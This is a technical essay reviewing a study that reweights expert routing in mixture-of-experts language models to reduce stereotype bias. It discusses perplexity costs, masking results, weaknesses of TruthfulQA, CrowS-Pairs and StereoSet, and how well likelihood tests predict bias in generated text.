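The main evidence for the entanglement account came from hard masking in OLMoE. Removing the ten experts with the highest φ reduced the TruthfulQA score by 6.3 points, while removing the ten with the lowest φ reduced it by 0.3. Lee and Choi concluded that bias and core knowledge are "deeply entangled within expert groups".

Even taken at face value, the result could show that demographically sensitive experts are useful, but not that they hold stereotypes. φ tends to be higher for experts that the router already selects often, and masking these should do more damage than masking experts that the model rarely uses. A fair comparison would mask insensitive experts that the router selects about as often.

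Masking also increases the weights of OLMoE's remaining experts, and the increase is larger when the removed experts are popular. *What We Keep of What We Forget* found that leaving the remaining weights at their original scale instead gave OLMoE 3.1 to 4.5 points more accuracy when a quarter to three quarters of its experts were removed. Ten experts are only about 1% of OLMoE's total, so the effect would be far smaller here, but it would shift the comparison in the direction that Lee and Choi found.

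TruthfulQA is also a poor measure of core knowledge. Random guessing scores 22.6% on the multiple-choice version, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). OLMoE's 25.0% on 300 questions is about one standard error above that, so its score had little room to show a loss of knowledge. DeepSeekMoE's apparent gain started from 22.3%, which is no better than guessing.

A higher score wouldn't necessarily have shown knowledge either. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, matched in format and length where possible to make such shortcuts less useful.

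The October masking results show no change above 1.5 points, so the study no longer gives a reason to believe that sensitive experts carry both stereotypes and knowledge. They still might, since the test is too weak to rule that out.

### Which March claims still stand

In the October version, all five models still route demographic prompts differently from neutral ones, but this difference gives little control over stereotype preference. That conclusion now includes OLMoE, which was previously an exception. Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3 still show no significant effect.

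Neither version found that reweighting had a measurable effect on generated text. The March version did report a shift in OLMoE's probabilities, and Lee and Choi suggested that the text stayed the same because later layers might recover the model's original output. The current version finds no reliable shift in the probabilities, so there is no longer a discrepancy to explain.

The March version's main lesson for the design of future models was that shared experts absorb the disruption caused by a penalty, which would explain why DeepSeekMoE kept its accuracy and OLMoE did not. That contrast between the two models has since disappeared. Qwen1.5-MoE already fit the explanation poorly, because it has a shared expert but showed no stereotype reduction. In the October version, penalties up to λ = 6 raised perplexity less in Mixtral and Qwen3, which have no shared experts, than in DeepSeekMoE.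 Shared experts may still reduce the disruption, but these experiments don't show that they do.

A second lesson was that a penalty must reach at least ten experts to have much effect on OLMoE. In October, none of the profiles limited to the highest-scoring experts moved stereotype preference by more than 1.5 points, so there is no large effect that such a threshold could explain. The advice to test generated text as well as probabilities is still sound and never depended on the OLMoE result.

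Lee and Choi had presented their explanation of why some models are controllable as a hypothesis formed after seeing the results. In a check that left out one model at a time, it correctly predicted the outcome for four of the five models (80%), the same score as always predicting that routing gives no robust control.

Online summaries can still repeat the March version's claims. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for Lee and Choi's paper carried the March abstract and a one-sentence summary that attributed the method's failure to entangled bias and knowledge. Both versions share one entry on the preprint server, so a summary written before the October revision can link to a paper that no longer supports it.

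## What the perplexity cost shows and what it hides

In the October version of the FARE study, reweighting the router barely changed stereotype preference. Perplexity rose by only 0.0% to 3.3% at the strengths the procedure chose, but a small average rise can hide large losses on a few tokens. When perplexity rises a lot, a model can look less stereotyped only because it has become worse.

The 50% perplexity budget had no influence on these figures, because the strongest penalty on the selection grid raised perplexity by only 11% in DeepSeekMoE and by no more than 4% in the other models. Lee and colleagues also ran a wider sweep, with λ up to 6, and recorded perplexity under each of their hard masks:

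| Model | Change in stereotype preference, λ up to 6 (points) | Perplexity relative to no penalty, λ up to 6 | Highest relative perplexity under any hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | −0.7 to +0.7 | 1.00 to 1.45 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeekMoE | −0.5 to +0.3 | 1.02 to 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Mixtral | −0.5 to +0.7 | 0.99 to 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −1.3 to +0.7 | 1.00 to 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3 | −0.8 to +0.5 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.01 |

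Stereotype preference did not fall steadily as λ and perplexity rose, so the penalty did not trade language quality for fairness. In every model, the change in stereotype preference switched sign somewhere along the sweep, and the largest fall, in Qwen1.5-MoE, came at λ = 1. By λ = 4, OLMoE's perplexity had reached about 1.45 times its baseline with no gain in fairness, so a developer willing to accept a much worse model would still not get a fairer one this way.

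Perplexity rose most in OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE, two of the three models whose selected weights normally sum to less than one. Removing experts enlarges the layer's output in these three models, which may explain part of the rise. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the perplexity of the third model, Qwen1.5-MoE, hardly moved in the sweep.

### How a damaged model can look fair

A model that chose at random would get the ideal score of 0.5 on CrowS-Pairs, so any intervention that pushes a model towards random choices lowers its measured bias.

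Meade and colleagues raised this problem in their survey of debiasing methods for older, dense models. One of the methods, SentenceDebias, works as follows for gender:

1. Collect sentences that contain gendered words such as "he" or "she".
2. Make a second copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped.
3. Find the main directions in which the model's internal vectors differ between the two copies.
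4. Subtract those directions from the model's vectors whenever it processes text.

One debiasing method lowered GPT-2's StereoSet stereotype score for gender from 62.65 to 56.05, about half the distance to the ideal of 50. It also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 30.2 to 65.5. Meade and colleagues conclude that when debiasing worsens a model's language this much, it is hard to tell whether the debiasing worked.

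If damage to the model made a share d of its choices random and left the rest unchanged, the stereotype score would move a fraction d of the way to 50. By this rough calculation, the observed fall requires a d of about 52%. StereoSet's language-modelling score, which also drifts to 50 under random choice, fell only from 91.01 to 87.43, which implies a d of about 9%. Uniform damage can't explain both figures. The method may have removed some gender bias, or damage may weaken fine distinctions, like the one between a stereotype and its opposite, well before it weakens the coarse one between sense and nonsense. The CrowS-Pairs gender score fell by only 0.76 points, which counts against a broad reduction in bias.

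Damage to a model can also push its bias score past parity, which is 50 on CrowS-Pairs. The religion version of SentenceDebias took GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score on religion from 62.86 to 35.24. Meade and colleagues suspect that this score is unstable because there are only 105 religion pairs.

### The combined score as a safeguard

Nadeem and colleagues designed StereoSet's ICAT score (Idealized Context Association Test) to combine a stereotype score with a language-modelling score, so that a useless model could not score well. The best model they tested in 2020 scored 73 out of 100.

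ICAT, the combined score, can reveal extreme damage to a model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, applied another method, iterative nullspace projection, to the smallest GPT-2. The stereotype score was 52, close to the ideal of 50, but perplexity rose from 25 to 6.7 × 10¹⁶. Spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 50,000, so the debiased model predicted text far worse than uniform guessing. Its language-modelling score was 40.98, which gives an ICAT of 40.98 × 48/50 = 39.3, compared with about 80 for the original model. Meade and colleagues got a perplexity of 42.5 with the same method on a GPT-2 of the same size, so something probably went wrong in the later implementation. Still, the broken model would have looked like a success if judged only by its stereotype score.

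A model's ICAT score can rise even when debiasing moderately damages its language modelling. By the ICAT formula, SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's score from 68.0 (91.01 × 37.35/50) to 76.9 (87.43 × 43.95/50), but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity. Both ICAT scores combine a stereotype score for gender with a language-modelling score for the whole test set.

The weak part of ICAT is its language-modelling score, which only measures whether the model gives a sensible option a higher probability than a senseless one. Liu and colleagues' own method, which edits only the vectors for occupation words, doubled the perplexity of the medium-sized GPT-2 from 18.5 to 36.9, yet this score stayed at 71.93. ICAT can therefore detect a model that no longer distinguishes sense from nonsense, but it is little help in detecting a perplexity rise of a few per cent, or even of 50%.

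### Does damage explain the large falls in OLMoE?

Two results in the FARE study look like this kind of damage. In March, OLMoE's stereotype preference fell by 4.4 points while perplexity rose to 1.96 times its baseline. In October, the inverted profile, which penalises the experts that respond least to demographic words, lowered the same preference by 6.1 points and raised perplexity from 29.5 to 53.9, a factor of 1.83.

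In the October case, the inverted profile set 58 of the 64 experts in layer 8 to zero. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, but only six could contribute, and they were the same six for every token. The router in that layer could only decide how to weight them. These six experts also had the highest φ. If they carried the model's stereotypes, routing every token through them should have raised stereotype preference. It fell instead, so damage to the model is the more natural explanation.

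By the coin-toss reasoning, about a third of the verdicts would have to become random to produce a fall of 6.1 points from 0.684. About 171 pairs would then switch away from the stereotype and 79 towards it. An intervention that specifically weakened stereotypes could produce the same net change of 92 with few switches towards the stereotype. Counting the switches in each direction under the inverted profile would therefore help to distinguish random damage from a specific weakening of stereotypes.

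Higher perplexity alone is not enough to reduce stereotype preference. In OLMoE, a random mask raised perplexity to 1.38 times its baseline and penalties raised it to 1.45 times, but neither had much effect on stereotype preference.

These results may be compatible if the severity of a disturbance affects which pairs it can flip. A mild disturbance flips pairs whose two sentences are almost equally likely. Those pairs probably lean in both directions about equally often, so the switches largely cancel. A severe disturbance can also flip pairs whose sentences differ widely in likelihood. If most of these favour the stereotype, as the overall preference suggests, the score moves towards 0.5. The October figures for the standard penalty fit the explanation for mild disturbances, since 40 pairs switched one way and 31 the other. The explanation for severe disturbances is a conjecture, because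 there are only two large falls, they come from different versions of the code, and no reported setting has a perplexity between 1.45 and 1.83 times the baseline.

Perplexity can also rise while the model's choices stay the same. If the probability of the right token falls from 0.8 to 0.6, perplexity on that token rises by a third, but the right token is still the most likely one. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this dependence on confidence mathematically in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, and show that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. They also prove, for a broad class of transformer models, that if a model predicts one sequence confidently and correctly, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite very low perplexity.

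### What a rise of 3.3% can conceal

At the chosen strengths damage on the scale of the inverted profile is out of the question, and the concern becomes the opposite one, that the average is too reassuring. Perplexity is the exponential of an average, so a rise of 3.3% means that the average loss per token went up by log(1.033) = 0.0325. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Very different patterns of harm produce the same figure:

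| Tokens that bear the loss | Loss on each of them (nats) | New probability of an affected token that had 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0325 | 48.4% |
| One in 10 | 0.325 | 36.1% |
| One in 100 | 3.25 | 1.9% |

Readers would not notice the first pattern. In the last, one token in every hundred has become almost impossible for the model to predict, and readers would notice if those tokens were names, numbers or the word "not".

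A model can change even when its perplexity rises by 0.0%, because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. In Mixtral and Qwen3, perplexity fell to 0.99 times the baseline at some penalty strengths. The layer-selection formula divides by the absolute change in perplexity, so a layer where the penalty improved the model's predictions counts as if the penalty had worsened them by the same amount.

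Perplexity has the same limits in research on compressing language models. The usual compression method, quantization, stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examined nine sets of quantized models and found that some lost the meaning of rare words while others kept it. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose along much the same curve in both groups, though it did reveal a build that was broken outright. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compression methods on financial tasks. Perplexity ranked the compressed models correctly for classification but not for questions about numbers, where one method, GPTQ, had better perplexity than another, AWQ, but worse answers throughout. No single figure could have shown that a third method, Wanda, kept much of the model's ability to classify but lost most of its ability to answer numerical questions.

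How well perplexity predicts accuracy also depends on the test. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 for HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation, and 0.20 for BoolQ, where it answers yes-or-no questions. As with CrowS-Pairs, a multiple-choice answer depends only on which option is more likely, so it can change with hardly any change in perplexity if compression shifts the probability of one option more than the others.

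### Where the choice of experts matters

These examples concern compression, which changes the weights themselves. For routing there is more direct evidence about which tokens are at risk. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, asked how much a model's prediction would change if the router had picked other experts. They used OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and two other models, and took text from solutions to hard mathematics problems that each model had written and got right. At each token they did the following:

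1. Take the 32 experts that the router scored highest in one layer.
2. Draw 32 alternative sets from them at random, favouring experts with higher scores. Each set has as many experts as the router's own choice.
3. Run the rest of the model with each set in turn and record the probability of the token that actually came next.
4. Sort the tokens by the average probability under the alternatives: confident (above 90%), ambiguous (50% to 90%) or fragile (50% or less).

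The results for the last layer of the two models that also appear in the FARE study were:

| | OLMoE: share of tokens | OLMoE: best set's lead over the router's choice (points) | Qwen3: share of tokens | Qwen3: best set's lead over the router's choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 52.5% | 0.1 | 78.7% | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 32.7% | 2.9 | 14.3% | 11.0 |
| Fragile | 14.8% | 20.8 | 6.9% | 20.4 |

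The choice among plausible experts matters a great deal on fragile tokens and very little on confident ones. The lead of about 20 points overstates what a better router could achieve, because the best of 32 draws, picked with knowledge of the right answer, will usually beat any single choice. Comparing the router with chance is fairer, but Qwen3's router did poorly by that standard too. Its choice was the best of the 33 sets on 0.8% of fragile tokens, while chance would give about 3%. For OLMoE's router, the figure was 6.4%.

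The FARE penalty replaces experts without regard to the token. Most replacements will make no difference to the token, which may be why changing the selection for 99.7% of tokens in OLMoE's layer 8 raised perplexity so little. A few will affect fragile tokens, for which the new set of experts may be much better or much worse than the old one.

Fragile tokens contribute heavily to perplexity, because a token with a probability of 40% adds about 0.9 nats to the total loss and one with 99.6% adds almost nothing. Judging by the average probabilities for Qwen3, the 6.9% of tokens that are fragile account for roughly 60% of the total loss. But perplexity combines the increases and decreases in their loss, so the net change can be near zero even if many predictions have changed.

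In two models, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of each model's parameters, to favor the better sets of experts on hard tokens. Both models then solved slightly more competition problems within a given number of attempts, although the probabilities of tokens predicted with high confidence stayed the same.

Their evidence is a limited guide to FARE. It comes from mathematical reasoning tasks, and the OLMoE figures are for the last layer, while FARE acts on layer 8. In Qwen3, the lead on fragile tokens was smaller in a middle layer, at 12.8 points. Each test also changed only one layer at one token, whereas a FARE penalty acts on every token and, in some models, on several layers at once.

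### Forced misrouting and masking

The alternative experts in that study were all plausible choices according to the router's scores. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) instead replaced each token's top-ranked experts with ones from the middle of the router's ranking. The average loss per token in an ordinarily trained MoE model rose from 3.187 to 7.249 nats, which they describe as 2.27 times the loss. Perplexity, however, rose 58-fold, from about 24 to about 1,400. Their training method, which puts more weight on experts that do badly, lowered the loss under misrouting only to 7.071 nats, a perplexity of about 1,180.

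Perplexity rose by at most 3.3% with this much rerouting, so the number of rerouted tokens is a poor measure of the harm to the model. The harm also depends on how far down the router's ranking the replacement experts are and on how many layers are changed. For instance, Engmann and colleagues did little harm when they removed nearly all the selected experts at a single position in OLMoE's layer 8.

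The rise in perplexity also depends on which experts are removed. The OLMoE mask that raised perplexity by 38% removed 20 experts chosen at random, and it did more damage than masks that removed 30 experts picked by φ. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B whose removal leaves the model repeating itself and unable to reason. They are the same experts whether the text is English, Chinese, mathematics or code. None of Lee and colleagues' masks raised Qwen3's perplexity by more than 1%, so probably none of them removed these experts. A longer or different list could include them, and φ would not show this, because it measures only the response to demographic words.

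Sharma and colleagues found that masking experts can damage a model's output even when the text looks fine. They masked the 30% of experts with the smallest weights in every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and asked it to translate computer programs. In a run of 100 prompts, 85 outputs were still valid code, but only 63 were identical or close to what the unmasked model wrote. In a run of 300 prompts, half were identical or close. Many of the failures were well-formed programs that solved a slightly different problem from the one in the prompt. In others, the model's reasoning appeared in the code. The mask worked as intended, with no token reaching a masked expert. These counts somewhat overstate the harm because the scoring also rejected some acceptable rewrites. Sharma and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so it is unknown how much it would have risen alongside these errors.

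### The text and the questions behind the cost figures

A perplexity figure is only as informative as the text it is measured on. Lee and colleagues used 200 short prompts to apply the budget and 150 prompts for the ratios in the sweep. Short prompts are a poor choice for three reasons.

A set of 200 prompts averaging 15 tokens each contains only 3,000 tokens, so a fault that affects one token in a thousand would turn up about three times. *Saying, Not Knowing* used 51,200 tokens for each of its perplexity figures and still missed the loss of rare words.

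The 150 prompts also give the model little context. The first words of any text are hard to predict, which is probably why OLMoE's perplexity on these prompts is as high as 29.5. If a penalty made the model lose track of a subject introduced three paragraphs earlier, this measurement would not show it.

The 200 prompts overlap with the benchmarks, so Lee and colleagues used some of the same material to measure bias and perplexity when choosing the settings and to run the final test. Measuring perplexity on sentences about demographic groups is reasonable, because that is where the penalty is meant to act. But the penalty applies to every token the model processes, and the prompts don't measure its effect on perplexity in program code, medical questions or long documents.

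TruthfulQA is the study's other check on quality, and accuracy on it changed by at most 1.5 points under any mask. Without a penalty, the models answered between 27.4% and 37.9% of the questions correctly in October. Guessing yields 22.6%, so the weakest model would lose only 4.8 points if it forgot everything it knew. With all 817 questions, the standard error at that level is 1.6 points, so the test would probably detect a total loss but could easily miss the loss of a quarter of the model's knowledge, which would lower the score by 1.2 points. With the 300-question version, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the test might miss even a total loss. The test is more useful for the strongest model, which has about 15 points to lose.

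TruthfulQA scores also depend on things other than knowledge. When Lee and colleagues put the sentence "You are a fair and unbiased assistant" before each question, Mixtral's accuracy changed by 9.7 points, more than six times the largest change under any mask. And since the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, a model that has got worse at imitating ordinary text might choose them less often and score higher. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is harmless.

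### What a better measurement would include

The text used to measure perplexity should be long, varied and separate from the bias benchmarks. It should include some passages that mention demographic groups and many that don't, with perplexity reported for each kind. If perplexity rises only on the passages that mention groups, the penalty is at least affecting the text a developer wants it to affect.

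For each token, the researchers could record the loss the penalty causes, d = log p(before) − log p(after), and report the gains and losses separately:

average d = (average of the losses) − (average of the gains).

A net cost of 0.0325 nats could come from losses of 0.0325 and no gains, or from losses of 0.50 and gains of 0.4675. Perplexity is the same in both cases, but the model has changed far more in the second. Measuring the share of tokens that lose more than one nat (a fall in probability of over 63%) would reveal rare but severe failures. Sorting tokens into Yoon and colleagues' three groups would show whether these failures occur on tokens that were already uncertain.

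Researchers could use the same token-level record to test whether a change in stereotype preference comes from the relevant words. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal words and calculates how much of the perplexity difference comes from those words. In a CrowS-Pairs sentence, the relevant words would be the group word and the words that express the stereotype. If the penalty changes the result mainly through punctuation or unrelated words, it has disturbed the model without weakening the association.

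Evaluations also need to pair perplexity with tasks on which the unpenalised model scores far above chance, such as reading comprehension, arithmetic and code, so that scores have room to fall if the model gets worse. Sharma and colleagues' comparison with the unmasked model's output is useful because it detects changes in content that leave the text fluent.

A limit on the rise in perplexity should be strict enough to exclude some models. When perplexity rises by 50%, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens falls to two thirds of its former value, and few developers would release such a model. The limit would mean more if researchers set it before seeing any results, at a level they could justify from the tasks, and then checked that the model met it on text not used to choose λ.

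## Whether the change reaches written text, and whether the tests measure bias

CrowS-Pairs scores measure how a model rates sentences that other people wrote. Users see text that the model writes itself, and an employer or a bank might act on its recommendations, so a lower score helps them only if those outputs change too. Lee and colleagues therefore tested generated text in four ways and found no consistent change. This is unsurprising, since the sentence probabilities had hardly changed. It is unclear whether these tests, or CrowS-Pairs, would have detected a real reduction in bias.

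### From sentence probabilities to text

A model almost never writes either sentence of a CrowS-Pairs pair. In the invented pair about a grandmother or granddaughter who needed help with a phone, the average log-probabilities were −2.90 and −3.05 per token. If each sentence is ten tokens long, their probabilities are about one in 4 trillion and one in 18 trillion. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, question whether we can learn anything meaningful about a model by ranking two such improbable sentences.

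A model writes one token at a time, and the rule for choosing each token can hide a change in the probabilities. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" a model gives "she" a probability of 60%, "he" 25%, "they" 10% and one other word 5%, and a penalty moves three points from "she" to "he". Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the model still writes "she" every time. The sampling settings in the FARE tests sharpen the probabilities (a temperature of 0.7) and then keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% (top-p). With these settings, the penalty lowers "she" from 78% to 73%, and "they" never appears. A small change can also have a large effect, because each token influences everything the model writes after it.

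*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) measured how often likelihood tests and generation tests of misgendering conflict. Misgendering here means using the wrong pronoun for someone whose pronouns the text has already given. For each item, the study compared the pronoun that made a sentence most probable with the pronoun the model used when it wrote freely, using six models that included Mixtral 8x7B. The two tests disagreed on 20.2% of items.

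Agreement was much higher when the test sentences came from the model's own writing. For Mixtral 8x7B, the correlation between the two verdicts was between −0.04 and 0.06 on one set of ready-made templates, depending on the pronoun, and between 0.40 and 0.69 on sentences built from text the model had just generated. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the verdicts on the templates were often lopsided, which leaves little variation to correlate, and because a model tends to assign high probability to a sentence it has just written. Still, CrowS-Pairs resembles the templates more than it resembles a model's own text.

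### Four tests of generated text

Lee and colleagues compared text with and without the penalty in the four models to which they applied one. The tests were:

1. BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings, supplied 1,353 prompts about people of different genders and races. Each model wrote four continuations per prompt in each condition, or 10,824 in total. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, rated their toxicity from 0 to 1.
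2. Templates such as "Most … individuals tend to be" supplied 220 prompts about 11 groups. The main measure is the number of negative words per completion, from a list of 60.
3. StereoSet supplied 1,218 contexts. The score compares the wording of the model's continuation with the dataset's stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones. It runs from −1 (closer to the anti-stereotype) to +1 (closer to the stereotype).
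4. Templates that invite stereotypes, such as "Everyone knows that … people are", supplied 594 prompts about 22 groups. Each model wrote four continuations per prompt in each condition, and the measure is the share that contain a negative word.

Both conditions used the same random seeds, which reduces differences due to luck in sampling. The table gives each result without and then with the penalty:

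| Measure | OLMoE | Mixtral | Qwen1.5-MoE | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD | 0.0067 → 0.0085 | 0.0040 → 0.0035 | 0.0036 → 0.0040 | 0.0026 → 0.0028 |
| Negative words per completion | 0.145 → 0.159 | 0.150 → 0.168 | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.114 → 0.127 |
| Overlap with StereoSet stereotypes | −0.028 → −0.034 | −0.047 → −0.048 | −0.040 → −0.034 | −0.047 → −0.058 |
| Inviting prompts: texts with a negative word | 10.7% → 10.7% | 7.4% → 7.2% | 8.6% → 9.0% | 6.5% → 5.9% |

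Only one of the 16 changes has a p-value below 0.05, and it is in the wrong direction. OLMoE's toxicity rose (p = 0.019), though the effect is tiny (Cohen's d = 0.06). Lee and colleagues ran 135 tests on each model's text, including some on subgroups, and the smallest p-value after correction was 0.65.

In 540 independent tests, chance alone should produce about 27 p-values below 0.05. Lee and colleagues mention six, all of them increases on BOLD. The tests overlap, so this isn't a precise comparison, but it suggests that many of the measures hardly varied. For example, if almost no text contains an insult in either condition, the insult score can hardly change.

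### What the generation tests could miss

Toxicity on BOLD was below 1% in every model, so a penalty could have lowered it only slightly. Toxicity is also a poor measure of stereotyping. Biographies that give every woman a supportive husband and every man a brilliant career are stereotyped but not toxic.

Word lists have a similar problem. Counting negative words would flag "It is wrong to call them lazy" even though it rejects the stereotype, and would miss stereotypes in positive terms, such as "they are naturally good at maths". Lee and colleagues also counted positive words and stereotype words specific to each group, but the stereotype words cover only 11 of the 22 groups in the inviting prompts.

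The StereoSet score depends on shared words and pairs of adjacent letters, so a continuation that expresses the same stereotype in different words may score zero. All four models had slightly negative scores before any penalty, which means they already leaned towards the anti-stereotype on this measure and there was little stereotyping to reduce. Their sentence probabilities on CrowS-Pairs, however, leaned towards the stereotype.

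The tests also differ in how small a change they could detect. In the templated completions, the number of negative words rose in all four models, but only by three to five words over 220 texts. With so few words, even a change of a third would be hard to distinguish from chance. The prompts that invite stereotypes are more informative because OLMoE wrote 2,376 texts in each condition, about 250 of which contained a negative word. If we treat the texts as independent, the test would probably have detected a fall from 10.7% to about 8%. It found no such fall, which is reasonable evidence that the penalty didn't make OLMoE much less negative about the groups, but not that its text was equally stereotyped.

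No human raters read any of the text. By contrast, two members of Subramonian's team annotated 2,400 generations themselves. The team's automatic rule checked only the first pronoun in each text, so it missed wrong pronouns that came later and sometimes counted pronouns that referred to someone else. Models also repeated a person's name instead of using a pronoun, or called Elizabeth a girl after the text had given Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him. A rule that only checks pronouns would miss both patterns.

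Tests with short prompts may also be a poor guide to bias in longer text. Subramonian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lum and colleagues that found template tests did not predict bias in stories, user profiles or exercises for people learning English. The FARE continuations were at most 60 tokens long on BOLD and 50 on the inviting prompts.

### Faulty pairs and a doubtful target

The likelihood benchmarks also have faults. Blodgett and colleagues listed possible faults and checked random samples of 100 items from several benchmarks for them. Only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample had none. Every item sampled from the whole-sentence half of StereoSet, which Lee and colleagues use, had at least one.

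Some CrowS-Pairs items have serious faults. One compares a bet on a Scottish horse with a bet on an American one. Another contrasts a construction worker's wheelbarrow with a wheelchair stuck in gravel, where the wheelbarrow is more likely for reasons unrelated to attitudes towards disability. In a third, someone has very little money because he is poor in one version and because he is rich in the other, so the second version contradicts itself.

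Nangia and colleagues had reported that annotators validated 80% of a sample of CrowS-Pairs items, compared with 62% for StereoSet's within-sentence items. Blodgett and colleagues applied a stricter test that also counted spelling mistakes and inconsistent capital letters. Even when they ignored such basic errors, only 7% of the CrowS-Pairs sample passed. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) also describes considerable noise in both datasets and cleans the data before using it. Lee and colleagues used a later multilingual release of CrowS-Pairs, in which the share of faulty pairs may differ.

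Faulty pairs can hide a real effect. If only a fifth of the pairs properly test a stereotype and the penalty has no net effect on the rest, a 10-point fall on the sound pairs would appear as a 2-point fall overall. The FARE results make a fall of more than about 2.2 points on the full benchmark unlikely. They don't rule out a much larger fall on the sound pairs, but they don't provide evidence of one either.

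The target of 0.5 is also questionable. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the benchmark's creators never justified it or balanced the pairs so that an unbiased model would reach it. A good model should give a higher probability to the version in which the man with little money is poor, even if the benchmark labels that version stereotypical. And if a sentence is demeaning whichever group it names, a good model should give both versions a low probability rather than equally high ones.

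*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes an unbiased model differently, as one that gives the stereotypical sentence an equal or lower likelihood. By that standard, a score of 0.3 could be fine, but under FARE's selection rule it would be as far from parity as 0.7. Lee and colleagues call parity an operational objective, not a guarantee of fairness.

### Sentence length and the missing BBQ score

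Average log-probability per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the group words. Suppose two sentences have the same total log-probability of −30, but one has 10 tokens and the other has 11 because its group word splits in two. Their averages are −3.00 and −2.73, so the longer sentence scores higher despite being equally likely. In more than a third of CrowS-Pairs items, the two sentences have different token counts under OLMoE's tokenizer.

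Later tokens also tend to be easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that the average log-probability in generated text rose by about 0.15 for every 10 tokens after the twentieth. The effect on CrowS-Pairs is probably smaller because its sentences are short.

In StereoSet, the average can favour the shorter option instead, because Lee and colleagues average over the context as well as the continuation. If a 10-token context averages −2 and two continuations both average −3, the overall average is −2.33 with a 5-token continuation and −2.47 with a 9-token one. The shorter continuation scores higher only because the higher-averaging context makes up more of the string.

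Three of the five models have no special token to mark the start of a text, so the first real token gets no score. When a sentence begins with the group word, the score leaves out part or all of that word's probability in these three models but includes all of it in the other two. These problems affect comparisons between models more than before-and-after changes, but they still influence which pairs are nearly tied and so likely to switch.

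BBQ could have provided a better test, but Lee and colleagues could report only its accuracy, which was near zero on ambiguous questions. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, give the formulas for the missing bias score:

bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

ambiguous bias = (1 − accuracy) × bias.

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, chooses "unknown" twice and names the stereotyped person 60 times. Its bias score is 0.98 × (2 × 60/98 − 1) = 0.22. If a penalty reduced those 60 answers to 50, the score would fall to 0.02 and accuracy would stay at 2%. Because the models almost always name one of the two people, these questions would show directly whether the penalty changes which person they name.

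### Do likelihood measures predict behaviour?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether bias inside a model predicts bias in its use. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) recounts that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two across hundreds of trained models in 2021 and found no reliable correlation. Several other studies from the early 2020s reached similar conclusions, most of them using masked language models fine-tuned for a particular task.

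Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, suspected that earlier studies found weak correlations partly because of the measures they chose. A study might compare sentence probabilities from one dataset with a classifier's rating of generated text from another. These measures are so different that they might correlate poorly even if a model's biases carried over perfectly.

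Sivakumar and colleagues measured bias in the same way in a model's plain next-token predictions and in its answers to multiple-choice prompts. They used 3,160 sentences from WinoBias, in which a pronoun could refer to one of two people identified by occupation, such as a doctor and a nurse. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Over 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in each of four dense models.

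This is strong evidence that prompting preserves the pattern of bias, but not that the size of the bias stays the same. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers used a multiple-choice prompt, although the correlation was still 0.94. The comparison is also between two forms of the same question about the same sentences. Writing a reference letter differs much more from ranking CrowS-Pairs sentences, so the result is weaker evidence about bias in that kind of text.

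The results for other groups are more mixed. On questions from BBQ, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The age figure comes from only two classes, old and not old, over five random seeds. With two classes, a high correlation shows little except that the same class scored higher both times.

The older and newer findings are therefore compatible. Further training changes a model's weights, which can weaken the link between its earlier biases and its later behaviour, whereas prompting leaves the weights unchanged. A correlation across occupations within one model also measures something different from a correlation across models. The type of measure may matter too. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, note that the weak correlations came from measures that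 use a model's internal representations directly. They cite evidence that prompt-based association tests predict biased behaviour better. CrowS-Pairs belongs with the direct measures because it uses the model's probabilities.

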